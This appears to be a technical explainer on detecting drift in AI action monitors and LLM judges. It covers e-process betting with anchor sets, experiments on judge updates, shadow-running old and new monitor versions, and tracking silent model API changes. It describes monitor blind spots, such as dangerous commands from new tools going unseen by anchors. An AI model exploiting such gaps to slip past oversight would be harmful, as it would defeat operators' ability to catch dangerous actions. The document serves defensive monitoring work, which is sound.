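An e-process lets a team check the data after every observation without increasing the chance of a false alarm. Ramdas and colleagues describe it as a bet. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. The more the stake grows, the stronger the evidence against the claim.

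The bet works well with an anchor set, a fixed set of actions with frozen reference labels that the current monitor judges again at intervals. Suppose the monitor got 5% of its anchors wrong at launch, and the team fears that the rate has risen to 15%. Each time the monitor judges a randomly chosen anchor, the team multiplies the stake by the probability of that result under the feared rate, divided by its probability under the launch rate:

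- After an error, the multiplier is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.
- After a correct verdict, it is 0.85 / 0.95 = 0.895.

If the error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1, so the bet is fair. After 40 anchors, the stake would have shrunk to 0.13 with 2 errors or grown to 16.6 with 6. A seventh error on the next anchor would raise it to about 50.

The team raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the feared rate is true, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.15 × ln 3 + 0.85 × ln 0.895 = 0.070 per anchor. At that pace, it would reach ln 20, or about 3.0, after about 43 anchors. The average wait for an alarm is closer to 48 anchors, because the last error usually takes the stake well past 20.

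The choice of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, which *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) states for bets of this kind. If nothing has changed, then

probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α ≤ α.

With α at 5%, the limit is 20. The chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life is then at most 5%, however often the team checks and whenever it decides to stop. An ordinary test has a 5% chance of a false alarm at every check.

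The guarantee depends on an accurate launch rate. If the monitor's true error rate at launch was 7%, the bet would be slightly favourable from the start, and the limit on the chance of a false alarm would be about 24% instead of 5%. The team can avoid this by having the monitor judge the whole anchor set at launch.

Ville's inequality also doesn't guarantee that the team will detect a real change. Over many anchors, the stake in this bet tends to shrink unless the error rate is above about 9%, so the team could easily miss a rise from 5% to 8%. More flexible versions adjust the size of the bet as results come in.

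Late changes are even harder to detect, because the stake shrinks while the monitor is working well. After 1,000 quiet anchors, it would typically be so small that the team would need hundreds more anchors to notice a change. Farran's solution is to divide the stake among bets that start at every possible time, with 1/2 on the first, 1/6 on the second, 1/12 on the third and so on. Another solution is to top the stake back up to 1 whenever it falls below that, which is CUSUM again in logarithms. Topping up removes the limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm, but the method in *E-detectors* (2022) guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms.

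| Version of the bet | Anchors needed if the change comes at once | If it comes after 1,000 quiet anchors | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bet, alarm at 20 | 43 | 765 | At most a 5% chance, ever |
| Stake divided among start times, alarm at 20 | 53 | 239 | At most a 5% chance, ever |
| Stake topped up to 1, alarm at 1,000 | 98 | 98 | At least 1,000 anchors apart on average |

These are rough averages that ignore the final jump past the limit. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods that limit the chance of any false alarm often take longer to detect a change. For a monitor that may run for years, a false alarm every 1,000 anchors is probably acceptable in exchange for finding a late change in less than half the time. A team could also start a new bet at each announced update, when a change is most likely, as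 long as it divides the 5% among the updates it expects.

### Li's experiment with anchors and two alarms

A change in the work or in the model judging it can trigger an alarm on ordinary traffic. Li combined a stream of new items with an anchor set to separate the two causes. The experiments simulate a company that uses an AI judge to score its product's output. One e-process tracks the scores on new items and raises an alarm if quality seems to have fallen. A second tracks the gap between the judge's scores and fixed human labels on the anchors. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if that gap changes, the judge must have changed.

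When the alarms go off, this rule assigns the cause:

1. If neither alarm goes off, nothing has changed as far as anyone can tell.
2. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the quality alarm, the judge has changed.
3. If the quality alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within that window, the product has changed.

The window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores on new items, and the quality alarm may go off first. If the product and the judge both change, the rule attributes the change to the judge. The team must then restore a trustworthy judge before it can learn anything about the product.

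Li used two public datasets with human ratings, each with 1,498 items. HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants, scored on five qualities such as correctness, and TL;DR contains summaries, scored on four. Li ran 60 simulated streams per condition, each with 1,200 items and any change starting at item 300. In the main design, the judge scored 30% of new items and rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. For HelpSteer2, the anchor alarm used ten separate bets, one for each direction of change on each quality, so Li set the limit at 100 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 10%.

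For a realistic update, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of anchors made a large difference to how often the anchor alarm noticed:

| Anchor set | Anchor checks after the change | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 anchors, one check per 20 items | 45 | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 anchors, one check per 8 items | 112 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
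| 200 anchors, one check per 5 items | 180 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Li increased the size of the set and the frequency of checks together, so the table doesn't show the effect of each separately. The frequency probably explains most of the difference, since 45 checks are very few for detecting such a small shift. Even in the best design, detection typically took about 500 items, or 100 anchor checks.

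The anchor e-process also did much better than two standard methods on the same anchor checks:

| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams (HelpSteer2, TL;DR) | Update detected (HelpSteer2, TL;DR) |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test, repeated after every check | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley, tuned on unchanged streams | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |
| Anchor e-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |

The z-test is an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores, and Li calls it the industry's default. It raised alarms in 16 of the 60 HelpSteer2 streams before the judge changed. The e-process's 97% in this table is probably the 60 of 60 result above, excluding two alarms that came too early.

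The new model was more lenient, so it couldn't have set off an alarm for falling quality. This partly explains why the rule never wrongly attributed a change to the product in this test. Li therefore also prompted the original judge to be stricter, which lowered the quality scores. The rule then wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams with a window of 50 items, and in 10 of 120 with a window of 300. On TL;DR, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further and the anchor alarm went off sooner, the larger window reduced these errors from 5 of 120 to none.

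With too few anchors, a company might mistake a change in the judge for a drop in product quality and roll back a healthy product, which can be worse than missing the change. In another test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores and used only 50 anchors, with a check every 20 items. The quality alarm went off long before the anchor alarm, and the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 58 of 60 TL;DR streams.

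The 60 streams for each condition are different random orderings of the same stored scores. They are good evidence about the statistical method but cover only one model update and one prompt change. Li's judges scored the quality of text on graded scales, whereas an action monitor approves or blocks an agent's action. The method should also work for action monitors, since an error on an anchor is easy to count, but nobody has published that experiment.

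The simple bet needs about 60 checks on dangerous anchors to detect a miss rate rising from 17% to 30%, but about 1,900 checks on ordinary safe anchors to detect a false-block rate doubling from 0.4% to 0.8%. Safe actions that resemble dangerous ones would be more useful anchors, because the monitor is more likely to change its verdict on them. The monitor's error rate on these anchors would be much higher than on real traffic, so an operator could use it to detect a change but not to estimate the real rate.

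### When the traffic changes and the monitor doesn't

Anchors can't reveal the monitor's errors on kinds of action that didn't exist when the team chose the anchors. If agents start using a new deployment tool and the monitor approves all of its dangerous commands, the anchor results won't change.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) study this kind of failure in *PromptOps*. They call it judge drift, meaning that a fixed judge agrees less with human judgement because the cases have changed. They had AI judges score 500 turns of online shopping conversations from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias and toxicity, and changed the mix of conversations after turn 214. At scheduled points, a stronger model revised the judge's prompt using human scores from earlier turns.

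No revision took place between turns 164 and 265, so the judge was the same before and after the traffic changed. For one method of revising the prompt, with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge, the average error rose from 0.37 to 0.66 points. The revised prompt's error was 58% lower than the original prompt's before the change and 12% higher afterwards. Judging by these percentages, the original prompt did better on the new conversations than on the old ones. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that the revisions had specialised the judge to the earlier traffic, though they didn't test this. A monitor whose developers keep adjusting its prompt to fix past misses could have the same problem.

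Later revisions brought the error down to 0.52, still above its level before the change. Revising the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4 gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 when revisions followed the schedule. But the researchers supplied the correct human score immediately after every turn. An operator that relabels 300 approvals a week would not have these immediate scores, and 20 consecutive approvals would almost always contain nothing dangerous.

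Alarms that need no labels react faster than checks that use them. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared recent scores from safety classifiers with a reference set and detected about 87% of artificial changes in the traffic, typically within 40 items. Leong stresses that these are changes in the scores rather than losses of accuracy. The traffic also mostly switched from harmless prompts to harmful ones, which is a far more obvious change than the addition of a new tool in deployment. Such an alarm can prompt a team to relabel more actions that week, but the team still needs those labels to find out whether the errors have changed.

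Even with labels, monitoring can take a long time to detect a small change. In a test of automatic decisions on customer requests, *Available Guardrails* (2026) changed the correct outcome for a small share of requests without changing the requests themselves. At a severity of 2.5%, monitoring detected the change within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of cases.

### A weekly review at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly review of an AI judge at Netflix. The judge checks short explanations of why the service recommends a title, such as a comparison with a film the member has watched. It sends bad explanations back for revision and drops those that still fail after three retries.

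Each week, the team samples about 300 explanations from three strata, which are those the judge passed at once, those it passed after revision and those it dropped. The strata stay the same so that weeks are comparable, but the sample favours newer titles, where the content is most likely to be unfamiliar to the judge. At least three people label each explanation. The team then scores the judge and each person against the majority label, for example on the share of bad explanations they caught. An alert goes out if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the human average.

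The alert never went out during a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, but people reading the explanations repeatedly found problems that did not show up in the agreement scores. Whether some explanations were acceptable depended on how confidently they were worded. An explanation could compare two stand-up specials that matched in genre and tone but whose comedians came from very different cultural backgrounds. Other explanations met every required criterion and were still confusing. Because the criteria were incomplete, a judge and a reviewer could both apply them correctly and miss the problem.

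An operator should adopt the sample review before the alert. The alert's limit depends on the reviewers' scores and how much they differ, so the judge can pass more easily in a week when the reviewers do badly. Kong and colleagues intended this, so that a hard sample wouldn't count against the judge. But suppose three reviewers catch 95%, 90% and 70% of the bad explanations. Their average is 85% and their standard deviation is 13 points, so a judge that caught only 60% would pass. That may be acceptable for film recommendations, but an operator whose monitor guards a production database also needs a fixed limit, based on the miss rate it accepted at launch.

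Most weekly samples of 300 approvals would contain nothing dangerous, so the operator would also learn more by oversampling risky commands and new tools, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

### Running the old and new monitors side by side

An operator that knows an update is coming can measure its effect directly by running both versions of the monitor on the same actions for a few weeks. One version controls the agent, and the other only records its verdicts. The operator then relabels the actions on which the two versions disagree.

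Suppose both versions review 100,000 actions and disagree on 400. The new version approves 250 that the old one blocked, of which 20 prove dangerous. It blocks 150 that the old one approved, of which 8 prove dangerous. The new version missed 12 more dangerous actions than the old one and made 88 fewer false blocks. The operator can calculate both differences without searching the roughly 99,000 actions that both versions approved, because any dangerous ones among them count equally against each version. McNemar's test gives (20 − 8)² / 28 = 5.1, so the extra misses are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

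The share of actions on which the versions disagree, here 0.4%, is also a useful warning sign. *RADE* (2026) proposes this statistic for comparing successive versions of AI systems. It recommends measuring disagreement on a fixed set of requests and also running tests on a fresh set that differs from past traffic. It treats a disagreement as a reason to look at the request, since the new decision may be better. A monitor can also give different decisions on the same action, so the operator should run the old version twice on a sample to see how much disagreement is noise.

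Only one version of the monitor can control the agent, so the comparison leaves out what would have happened under the other. If the new version would have blocked a command that actually ran, the operator never finds out what the agent would have tried next. Some of those later attempts might have been harder to judge.

The comparison also works only when someone announces the update. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced updates. For more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities of the first word or word fragment in the reply. These probabilities normally fluctuate around a stable average, and a lasting jump suggests the provider has changed something. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, an average of 0.86 per service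 per year.

No provider confirmed a change, and two declined to share details, although one of them said it makes changes regularly. Almost all the suspected changes were in open-weight models hosted by companies other than their developers. The researchers found none on OpenAI's 19 services and didn't track Anthropic's, so the results are weak evidence that the models behind auto mode or Auto-review change silently. The method also can't show whether a change affects anyone's work. But checking one service every hour for a year would cost only about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, so where a provider reveals these probabilities, an operator could check them hourly and run its whole anchor set as soon as they jump.

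*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function generated by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, and suggests that a silent change was the cause. One output is weak evidence of a change, because the same model can write different code each time. If a monitor's verdict on one anchor changes, the team should repeat that anchor several times before looking for an update.

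### Replacing anchors and checking old labels

An anchor set gradually stops resembling the traffic. Li recommends refreshing it periodically but leaves open how best to do so. If an operator replaced the whole set at once, error rates from before and after wouldn't be comparable, because a change could come from the new anchors or from the monitor. The operator can avoid this by replacing a quarter of the set at a time and having the same version of the monitor judge both the outgoing and incoming anchors. If the monitor gets 5% of the outgoing anchors wrong and 9% of the incoming ones, the difference of 4 percentage points comes from the anchors. The operator then measures a new launch rate for the updated set and starts a new bet. The operator should avoid replacing anchors in the same week as a monitor update.

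New anchors should come from recently relabelled traffic, especially traffic involving tools and commands that the old set lacks. Some of the old anchors are worth keeping for as long as their labels are valid, because only they allow a direct comparison with launch.

Frozen labels can become wrong when a written rule changes, as Anthropic's rule on pushes to the main branch did. The operator then has to relabel the affected anchors and recalculate the old monitor's error rate under the new rule.

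Relabellers can also change their standard without anyone rewriting a rule. To check for this, a team can mix some actions it labelled in March into November's batch, with dates and old labels removed. Suppose relabellers judge 200 old actions again, and 14 labels change from dangerous to safe while 2 change from safe to dangerous. As with a lone expert's repeated labels, this imbalance suggests a looser standard, unless many safe actions were wrongly labelled dangerous in March. Using only old actions that two people independently gave the same label makes such errors less likely. If the standard has loosened, some of the apparent improvement in the monitor's miss rate since March is due to the change in labelling.

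At Netflix, the reviewers and the AI judge work from the same guidelines, so revising them changes both sets of judgments at once. Agreement between the reviewers and the judge can stay high even as the standard for a good explanation changes. Measuring that change would require judging old explanations again under the new guidelines.

Each of these checks holds something different constant, so together they can narrow down the cause of a change:

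| What changed | Current monitor on old anchors | Error rate in fresh samples | Old actions relabelled today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor | Changes | Usually changes | Labels stay the same |
| The traffic | Stays the same | May change | Labels stay the same |
| The labelling standard | Stays the same while labels are frozen | May change | Labels change |

Several rows can apply at once. A new model often arrives with new rules and new agent features, and a team that adopts all three on the same day may be unable to separate their effects. Introducing them a few weeks apart, where the vendor allows it, takes little extra work and makes the log much easier to interpret.
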